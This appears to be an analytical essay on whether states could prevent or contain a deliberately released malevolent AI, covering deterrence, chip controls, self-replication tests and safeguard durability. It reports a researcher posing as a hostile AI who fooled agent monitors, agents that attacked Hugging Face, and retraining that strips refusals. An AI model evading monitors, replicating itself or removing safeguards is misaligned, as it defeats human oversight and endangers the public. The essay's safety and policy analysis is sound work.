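Jason Ross Arnold attacked the scheme on this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and buildings are visible, but they are a poor guide to what a laboratory has discovered, so a rival could miss a breakthrough or panic over a harmless project. The paper's answer is that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, their staff's messaging program. That seems too optimistic, because staff messages reveal only what the staff know, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing after one of its teams noticed a warning sign.

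David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the scheme needs changes before it can meet the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is deciding what would entitle a rival to strike. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a company can hand its research over to machines gradually, so there is no clear point at which a strike becomes justified.

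Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). They argued that a country could restart a sabotaged training run, perhaps somewhere better hidden, whereas it could not recover from a nuclear war in a year or two. They also warned that an attack on a data centre could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues had already addressed some of these objections. They prefer cyberattacks to missiles and want data centres far from cities. They accept that the standoff would not last for decades, but think it would give states time to agree on ways to check on one another. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse.

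That defence may be right, but the paper itself gives a strong reason to doubt that states would show restraint if nobody threatened them. During the Cold War some people said "Better dead than Red", meaning that nuclear war was preferable to defeat. The paper argues that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of their system rather than fall behind. If three powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

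It contrasts this with the first atomic bomb test. Some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. They went ahead because they calculated that the risk was lower than that. A government that accepted a 10% risk would be exceeding Compton's limit by a factor of more than 30,000.

But even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would deter bids for dominance, which differ from malevolent releases. A state racing for dominance wants to keep control of its system. If it loses control, the result is a misaligned AI that nobody chose to release. A state that sends hacking agents against an enemy's power grid may not need a giant project that rivals could see and sabotage, because it could adapt models it already has. Destroying the data centre that trained the agents would not recall them once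 they were released.

MAIM might even encourage such weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to get better at cyberattacks on each other's AI projects, and agents built for this could presumably attack hospitals too. They also warn that AI could make attacks harder to trace, which would weaken the threat of retaliation. They don't expect MAIM to restrain terrorists or small pariah states, so they propose a separate policy of keeping chips and dangerous models out of their reach.

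### Where the United States and China stand

Neither of the two leading AI powers has made a public, binding promise not to build or release a harmful autonomous AI. The closest the United States has come is an accord that President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also covers only companies, so it would not restrain an army or an intelligence service.

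Trump has refused to slow AI down. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. In the same remarks, he called the technology almost completely good, but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

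Trump has been more willing to talk to China. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

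Such a channel could keep an accident from turning into a war. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The channel would do less against a deliberate release, because a government that had ordered one could use the channel to call it an accident, and that excuse would be believable after the incidents of 2026.

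The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that both countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

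Trump and Xi's pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI is weak evidence of restraint. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's official account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. The article also reports that Xi and President Joe Biden reached a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

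A state could keep this promise in full and still release a malevolent AI. The pledge is about machines that start a major operation by themselves, but when a general orders the release of a swarm of hostile agents, a human is involved in the decision. Neither side has said whether what the agents do afterwards, when nobody can recall them, counts as a further military decision.

Trump, who had resisted new rules in September, also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start. Four days before the announcement, the American Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent maintained that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.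 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research centre in Washington, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The September agreement called for officials to hold another exchange by November. The two governments set it for the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but there appears to be no published confirmation yet that it took place. Chinese negotiators had planned to discuss how to grade AI risks and how quickly each side must report a system that escapes or gets out of control, as 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reported in September. Those topics make sense for two countries worried about accidents, but they did not include a promise not to release such a system on purpose.

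## Whether major powers could stop or contain everyone else's release

A major power gains little safety by not releasing a malevolent AI if a terrorist group, a company or a smaller country releases one. The fourth premise therefore also requires states to prevent such releases. If they fail, safety depends on containing the AI. Governments have decades of practice at keeping others from getting nuclear and chemical weapons, but nobody has yet had to find and stop a powerful AI whose creator wanted it to survive.

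### Borrowing from arms control

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, also contains a plan for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and hostile small states. The plan is modeled on existing controls on weapons of mass destruction. Governments would restrict high-end AI chips as they already restrict the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and requiring chips that can report their location. Developers would guard the weights of the most advanced models as closely as states guard other sensitive information. AI companies would also watch for malicious customers, much as firms that make DNA to order can check orders for known pathogens and refuse to fill them.

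The comparison with nuclear material fails because a model's weights can be copied. Unlike stolen uranium, which is enough for only a limited number of bombs, stolen weights let a group run the model on any number of machines and give copies away. The developer may not even notice the theft, because it still has the original.

Monitoring customers works only for models that a company runs on its own computers. Anthropic could close the accounts of the hackers it called GTG-1002, but once someone has downloaded a model, nobody can cut off their access. Guarding a dangerous model's weights therefore has to include not publishing them, and one developer who publishes such weights anyway can undo every other developer's precautions.

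Chip tracking would do more to stop secret training than secret use. If the world has 10 million AI chips and governments can account for 99.9% of them, the missing 10,000 might be barely enough to train a frontier model. The same chips could fill 1,250 eight-chip machines, each able to run a large open-weight model.

### Fifteen ways to lose control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that governments go further and limit training itself. Governments would forbid any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. To enforce this, they would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and let rival countries check their compliance. People could keep using today's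 models.

The limit applies to training because running a model takes far fewer chips. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to police small computer rooms all over the world.

Barnett, who helped write the proposal, asks in *The Closing Window* how governments could lose the ability to carry it out. He lists 15 pathways in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers five almost irreversible.

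| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Training methods keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less computation, or models become dangerous when they run for longer | Developers spread training over many small sites; restrictions on research fail | None |
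| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that runs without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among states | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to enforce the rules |

Hardware is the easiest thing to control, because a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power and a few factories make virtually all the advanced chips. But smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or keep inspectors out of military data centres. Barnett proposes slowing the spread of chips by discouraging direct sales to small buyers, who could rent chips in large data centres instead. He also proposes that manufacturers build into each new chip a location check that the owner cannot switch off.

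A limit on training computation weakens as methods improve, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability. If one consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks controlling AI through hardware would probably become infeasible. Governments could try to slow research into better methods by regularly interviewing researchers about their work. However, researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and interviews would achieve much less once AI systems did the research.

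Dangerous models are the item on the list closest to malevolent AI. Barnett counts even a currently harmless model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to do catastrophic harm. A laboratory could therefore take one of these almost irreversible steps in good faith, by publishing a useful model that a stranger later turns into a weapon.

The political obstacles are easier to undo. A government can resist lobbyists, accept inspections it once refused, or start enforcing a rule it neglected. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which Washington and Moscow let each other monitor their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Such progress can also be reversed, as when Russia suspended its part in New START, the last of these treaties, in February 2023.

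Barnett's ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want an international halt to dangerous AI development. But his five worst cases all involve ideas or files that people can copy, and governments have a poor record of getting those back. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

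The ratings suggest that political agreement may come too late. Governments seem most likely to accept intrusive inspections after a disaster or a near miss, when some of the technical changes may already be permanent. Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to start tracking chips now, while it costs relatively little.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

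A developer that regretted training a dangerous model could delete the weights, but Barnett argues that other governments would have no way to confirm that every copy was gone.

Inspectors struggle to find hidden stocks even when the weapons are physical. Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries then destroyed. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed the Syrian government.

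A hidden copy of a model would be harder to find than a hidden stock of sarin, because a model fits on a portable drive and training leaves many copies. Inspectors could demand tamper-proof records of the whole training process, but the developer might still have taken a copy in a way the records don't cover. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks that creating such a model should lead at least to lasting surveillance of the developer and its use of chips, and that even this may come too late.

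A government that has deleted its copy will therefore look the same to its rivals as one that has kept it. The rivals then have a reason to keep theirs, and a thief could steal any copy that is kept.

### The country that does not sign

A treaty against dangerous AI could fail even if every major nation joined it. Pistono and Yampolskiy pointed out in 2016 that people who wanted to build a malevolent AI would need only one country, even a very small one, to stay out of the treaty, and they thought it reasonable to assume that at least one would.

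Even if each of the United Nations' 193 members had a 99% chance of signing a treaty and decided independently, the chance that all of them signed would be only about 14% (0.99¹⁹³). The true chance could be much higher, because governments do not decide independently and large countries put pressure on small ones. But a government that signs may still not enforce the treaty at home.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both sides. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine do today. But the United States and China both opposed a North Korean bomb and failed to prevent one, even though North Korea was poor and isolated. The country announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

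Barnett thinks states could manage a few holdouts through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. He expects serious trouble if the holdouts gather large numbers of untracked chips. That seems right for training. A small country with no chip factories would have to import thousands of chips and find the electricity to run them, and foreign intelligence services would probably notice. But a group that already has a dangerous model's weights needs only a few chips, which it could use in any country, including one that had signed the agreement.

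### How often prevention has to work

Prevention has to succeed against every serious attempt. If states stop a share s of attempts, and n attempts take place independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − sⁿ

| Attempts in ten years | States stop 95% | States stop 99% | States stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |

If someone attempts a release once a year and states stop 95% of attempts, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds within ten years. Stopping 99% cuts this to about 10%. If there is only one attempt in a decade, even a 95% success rate at stopping them looks fairly good. Prevention therefore depends heavily on how many people want to release such a system and have access to one.

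These success rates are invented, and no government can know its real rate because it cannot count the attempts it missed. Japan's police missed Aum Shinrikyo's germ attacks, which failed because the weapons the cult had made were harmless, but no state can rely on other attackers' weapons being harmless too.

The rate would also change over time. It might rise if investigators learned from each failed attempt, but it would fall if dangerous models became cheaper to train and run. Suppose the share of attempts that states stop falls by one percentage point a year, from 99% in the first year to 90% in the tenth. With one attempt a year, the chance that at least one succeeds over the ten years is 43%, compared with 40% if states stopped 95% every year.

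In these calculations, an attempt succeeds if the system gets out, even if states then contain it. If states could contain four out of five released systems before they did serious harm, stopping 95% of attempts would leave the same risk as stopping 99% and containing none.

### Whether a released AI could keep itself running

A system that stays on its creator's computer is fairly easy to stop once somebody finds the computer, but one that can replicate autonomously could copy itself elsewhere first. Barnett writes that some such systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, but that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult.

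Even simple worms can survive years of efforts to remove them. Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked most of the web addresses from which it collected instructions, so its makers could do little with it, but it was still on about 400,000 machines in 2015. An advanced AI might also be able to rewrite itself to get past such obstacles, which Conficker could not do.

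In 2023 the best AI models succeeded in about 5% of the self-replication tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By 2025 the figure was 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The newest models in the study came out in October 2025.

The tests are simplified, however. AISI built RepliBench to test separately the skills an AI would need to replicate, such as obtaining money and computers, copying a model's weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. The tests run in a closed environment with imitations of outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers. AISI reasons that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but it does not claim that a model that can do them all could replicate in the real world. The UK government likewise said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest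 picture yet* that AISI's results neither predict the future nor measure today's real-world risk.

An AI can score well on each stage of a task and still be unlikely to complete the whole task. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Someone who releases an AI already has its weights, so the AI can skip the stage of stealing them, which raises the figure to 22%. An AI that could retry after a failure would do better.

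AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted. This is reassuring about misaligned systems but much less so about malevolent ones, because a malevolent creator could tell the system to replicate.

A replicating AI must also pay for the computers it rents. Testers gave Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model $5,000 and four days on the internet, and told it to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026) by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also covers AI risk. A system that cannot earn money will stop when its funds run out, unless it can steal. But a rich creator could keep it running for a long time, since an eight-chip machine costs only about $280,000 a year at the rent assumed earlier.

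### What METR found inside the companies

The most thorough evidence on containment comes from METR's early 2026 study of AI models on four companies' own computers. METR examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. That would be an escape by the AI rather than a deliberate release by people.

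METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a hostile AI. With modest effort, he disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. 80,000 Hours reports that he still expected the company to catch a real rogue agent within days, or weeks at most, because the agent would have to take many actions to achieve anything. METR said the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could have read his notes, as they can usually read a model's written reasoning.

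The models were also poor at deception. Rein compiled 32 strategies for defeating the monitoring, half of them effective, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying which ones worked. METR found that agents were much weaker at stealth and at judging an opponent than at programming, where they can test their work and try again.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a public list of cases in which agents overstepped their bounds or deceived people. No agent in these cases had effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of these cases if the company used it. OpenAI did not use it in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

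That attack is broadly what one would expect from METR's findings. The agents got a long way while nobody was watching closely, and OpenAI quarantined the model behind most of the attack once it understood what was happening. But METR had also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, so its reassurance was never likely to hold for long.

The findings are also less reassuring about malevolent AI than about escapes. A company that investigates its own agents owns the computers, keeps the records and can cut the power. A malevolent AI might run on machines in several countries, and its creator would help it hide. No single investigator would have the complete view that Anthropic or OpenAI has of its own network.

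Governments would first have to work out what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Players acting as the president's senior security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need. A government that mistook such an attack for a rival's might retaliate against the country whose help it most needed.

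In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), RAND also urged developers to prepare quick, flexible containment measures and to study new containment methods. This advice suggests that the measures available in 2025 needed much improvement.

### Shutting down the internet

A government might have to try something much more drastic if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice: setting off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer, who works at RAND, presents the study as preliminary.

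Vox points out in an article on Vermeer's work that commercial AI models already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to every server it could reach. Shutting it down might therefore mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Vox gives the three measures mixed chances of success and says they would do significant damage to everyone else.

In 1962 the electromagnetic pulse from an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away. But a pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable hospitals, water pumps and the power grid, which may be what the AI's creator wanted. It also might not work, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses, as Barnett notes.

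Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though it would still stop payments, deliveries and much emergency communication. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet for five days in 2011, but no government controls the whole network. A copy of the AI on a disconnected computer would survive and could start spreading again when the connection came back.

A government would want to be very sure of the danger before taking either measure, and the AI could keep spreading while ministers decided. Both measures also harm everyone who depends on the network, so a government might reasonably decide that a moderately harmful AI would do less damage.

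### Sending a good AI after a bad one

Vermeer's third option resembles LeCun's remedy of using a second, narrower AI against the first. In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that the narrower AI would win if both had the same computing power, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent human.

Defenders would normally have more resources than attackers, which strengthens this argument. Major powers and large companies have far more chips than a terrorist group, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. Defenders could use that time to find and fix weaknesses in important software before a group with an open-weight model could exploit them.

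But a lead of several months protects only the computers whose owners install the fixes in that time. When WannaCry spread, many hospitals had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier.

LeCun's comparison with a virus also undermines his argument. A virus can kill a human because destroying a body is easier than keeping it healthy, and a malevolent AI would have the same advantage. It could itself specialize in destruction, while the defenders would have to keep everything working. Destroying the AI also would not cure people infected with a disease it had already helped someone spread.

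Suppose defensive AI gives each of 1,000 hospital networks a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, and the outcomes are independent. There is still a 63% chance that at least one network fails, but the expected number of failures is only one, so the defence has turned a national disaster into a local one. Limiting the damage in this way is probably the most realistic hope for attacks on computers. It would not be enough against a weapon that could kill millions in one successful attack.

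However skilled it is, a defensive AI that hunts down a rogue AI, rather than guarding a network, needs permission to enter the machines where the rogue AI is running. It also has to find those machines, and they may belong to people who don't know the rogue AI is there. If an American system broke into Chinese computers to destroy a rogue AI, Beijing might reasonably take this for an attack. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to in September 2026 could help, but only if Beijing believed the American explanation.

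The defenders also have to trust their own system. An AI that can break into computers worldwide and destroy a capable opponent would be very dangerous if it escaped or misunderstood its instructions. During the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI agents tried to protect private data from the others, but they did not save all of it. They were not specialised defenders, so this is a poor test of LeCun's idea, but it shows that good intentions in some agents may not stop the rest.

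Another approach is to protect the targets so well that nobody has to find the attacker. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A modern 256-bit encryption key, for example, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all. But a clever attacker could avoid that search, for instance by deceiving someone who has the key.

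*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such protection, if it worked, would stop a bad actor's AI as well as a misaligned one, and also a rogue state or a single company that tried to seize power. Even open-weight models would then no longer threaten humanity's existence.

That would make it the best form of state prevention, since it would work without tracked chips, a treaty that every country signed, or knowledge of who the creator was. But power companies, hospitals and water suppliers would have to replace a great deal of old equipment, and poorer countries might not be able to pay for it. The protection would also have to hold against AI systems that do not exist yet, so nobody could test it against them beforehand.

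## What the assumption about states does to the urgency of design safeguards

Even if states could reliably prevent a malevolent release, this would not support the reassuring argument's conclusion that design safeguards can wait. Safeguards are also meant to prevent accidents, which worry most of the people who develop them, and stopping terrorists does not keep a well-meaning laboratory from making a mistake.

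Another, simpler objection is that safeguards against malevolent AI are pointless because someone who wants an AI to attack hospitals will not build in a rule against it. Whether this objection is right depends on where the creator gets the model.

### Who can leave the safeguards out

A creator who trains a model from scratch decides everything that goes into it and can ignore other people's safeguards. But training a frontier model is so expensive that this creator is probably a large company or a state. If it is a major power, outsiders can do little to stop it, so the world depends mostly on that state's own restraint.

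A small group would more likely download somebody else's model, and would then have to remove or get around whatever safeguards its developer built in. Only a tamper-resistant safeguard would hinder the group much. It would also have to withstand other people's attempts to remove it, because a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for unskilled people to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

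Even ordinary safeguards can help a great deal when a well-meaning developer's system escapes, because the developer wants them to work and has no reason to remove them. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's commercial products, yet some of the agents still refused to take part. OpenAI would have wanted a full set of safeguards to prevent the attack, but nobody knows whether one would have done so.

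The objection is therefore correct about creators who can afford to train their own models. It needs more argument for the small groups that the third premise was meant to rule out, and it doesn't apply to accidents.

### What trust in states changes

An example with invented yearly figures shows how much depends on states. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of an accidental catastrophe, and that malevolent attempts would cause one with a 5% chance if no state intervened. Safeguards halve the first risk. They cut the second by only a fifth, because many malevolent creators would leave them out or remove them. If states stop a share s of malevolent attempts, safeguards reduce the yearly risk by

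0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × (1 − s) × 5%

The table adds the two risks together, which is accurate enough when both are small.

| Malevolent attempts that states stop | Yearly risk without safeguards | Yearly risk with safeguards | Risk that safeguards remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 4.5% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 point |
| 90% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.6 points |
| 99% | 1.05% | 0.54% | 0.51 points |
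| All | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

If states stop 90% of attempts rather than 50%, safeguards reduce the total risk by 0.6 percentage points rather than 1.0. The reduction never falls below 0.5 points, because that much comes from preventing accidents. But safeguards remove a larger share of the total risk when states stop 90% of attempts, 40% rather than 29%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of an accidental catastrophe. If that chance were 0.1% rather than 1%, safeguards would remove 0.55 percentage points of risk when states stop half of all attempts, but only 0.15 when they stop 90%. Someone like LeCun, who thinks a threat to humanity would have to be designed as one, can therefore consistently say that trust in states makes safeguards much less urgent, but someone who takes accidents seriously can't.

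The example also treats safeguards and policing as separate, although they may help each other. A group that needs two months to strip a model's safeguards has to rent chips, look for training material and perhaps ask strangers for advice. That gives investigators two more months to notice the group.

The assumption that safeguards cut malevolent risk by a fifth is a guess. Whether that figure is too high depends mostly on how well the safeguards survive tampering, which researchers have tested.

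### Safeguards added after training

Developers usually train a model on an enormous amount of text first and then teach it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can try to undo the refusal training by retraining the model on batches of new examples. A program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Researchers call each adjustment a step, and they often judge a safeguard by the number of steps it survives.

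*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, trying up to 40 settings for each attack. It scored the results from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general-knowledge test, since a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use to a terrorist.

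Every model had at least one weakness that let the attackers push its score above 0.74. Five of the 21 had extra defences against tampering. One of these defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. The team then applied seven defences to other models itself, and none withstood the attacks at full strength.

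Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a preliminary test, though, a model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 after retraining, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. One defence cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers adjusted it to suit the model. That attack resembles what might happen if a company retrained a model on its own documents without checking them carefully. Such carelessness is dangerous, because Hossain and colleagues found that even retraining on harmless material weakened the models' refusals. These defences may help a well-meaning developer, though they would hardly delay a determined group.

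Developers have also tried unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from models as well as train them not to share it. It has done little better. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke the best unlearning methods, which had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A model can't recover what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed biology texts as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model then decided which of them to discard during the last stage of training. The stricter version removed about 8% of all documents in the main stage. Filtering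 took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by retraining them on the missing subject. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid another safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

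But a model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it later. When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods together gave better protection than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

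O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find such documents could read them without the model's help. This is more reassuring about a chatbot that answers questions than about an autonomous agent, which could find the documents itself and then act on them unsupervised.

The claim that filtering is durable also came from the people who built the safeguard. According to Hossain and colleagues, a review of earlier defences found that researchers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when outsiders attacked them. So it mattered that other teams tried filtering too.

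### The 2026 results

The first new result was encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a text that mentioned medicine. They trained models of increasing size, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

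Filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest filtered model did only as well on medical texts as an ordinary model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was less effective, leaving the model equal to one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were also ten times as resistant to hostile retraining as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

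In October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reported a much more discouraging result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns patterns in protein sequences, much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. Biologists can use it to predict what a mutation will do, and developers often publish the weights.

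The team trained models without viral proteins, and the larger models were clearly worse at tasks involving viruses but still good at others. Retraining them on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost no more than about $80 in rented computing time, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

The cost of undoing the safeguard rose with the size of the model, so it might be much higher for a frontier model. For a model with 300 billion parameters, it would be about $8,000 if it rose in proportion to size, or about $800,000 if it rose with the square of the size. The higher cost would deter most individuals and some groups, but we can't tell from these experiments which estimate is closer, and a chatbot might behave differently from a protein model.

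Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They assume that 10,000 steps of retraining would recover the missing knowledge, but the original experiment found that the models were still resistant at that point, so the true cost may be higher. This is only slightly reassuring, since O'Brien and colleagues themselves concede that 10,000 steps isn't very many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost.

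The material for retraining may be a bigger obstacle than the computing power. The documents and tests behind the *Deep Ignorance* attacks cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they contained nothing very dangerous. A group that wanted dangerous material would need experts to find or write it. Viral protein sequences were much easier to obtain, because the team already had the ones it had removed.

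### Harmful goals are harder to filter out

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but a malevolent AI is malevolent because of the goals somebody gives it. Somebody can give those goals to a model that lacks rare knowledge. For example, a person can tell a model trained without texts about viruses to shut down a power grid, just as ChaosGPT's user told an ordinary model to destroy humanity.

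O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering cannot prevent what they call propensities, such as a willingness to write abuse or comply with harmful requests. In earlier experiments, models trained on fewer examples of abusive text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. A developer can, however, filter out precise scientific facts, because they come from a small number of documents.

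Hacking falls between the two. It takes detailed knowledge, but defenders need largely the same knowledge to protect a network. A developer who removed everything an attacker might use would end up with a model that few programmers wanted. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit skills so closely tied to useful ones. It also mentions an attempt at filtering that was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

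The assumption that safeguards cut malevolent risk by a fifth may be about right for engineered diseases, where both a lack of knowledge and the practical work hinder an attacker. A fifth is probably too high for hacking. This is unfortunate, because a cyberattack is the kind of attack a small group could most easily hand over to an autonomous agent.

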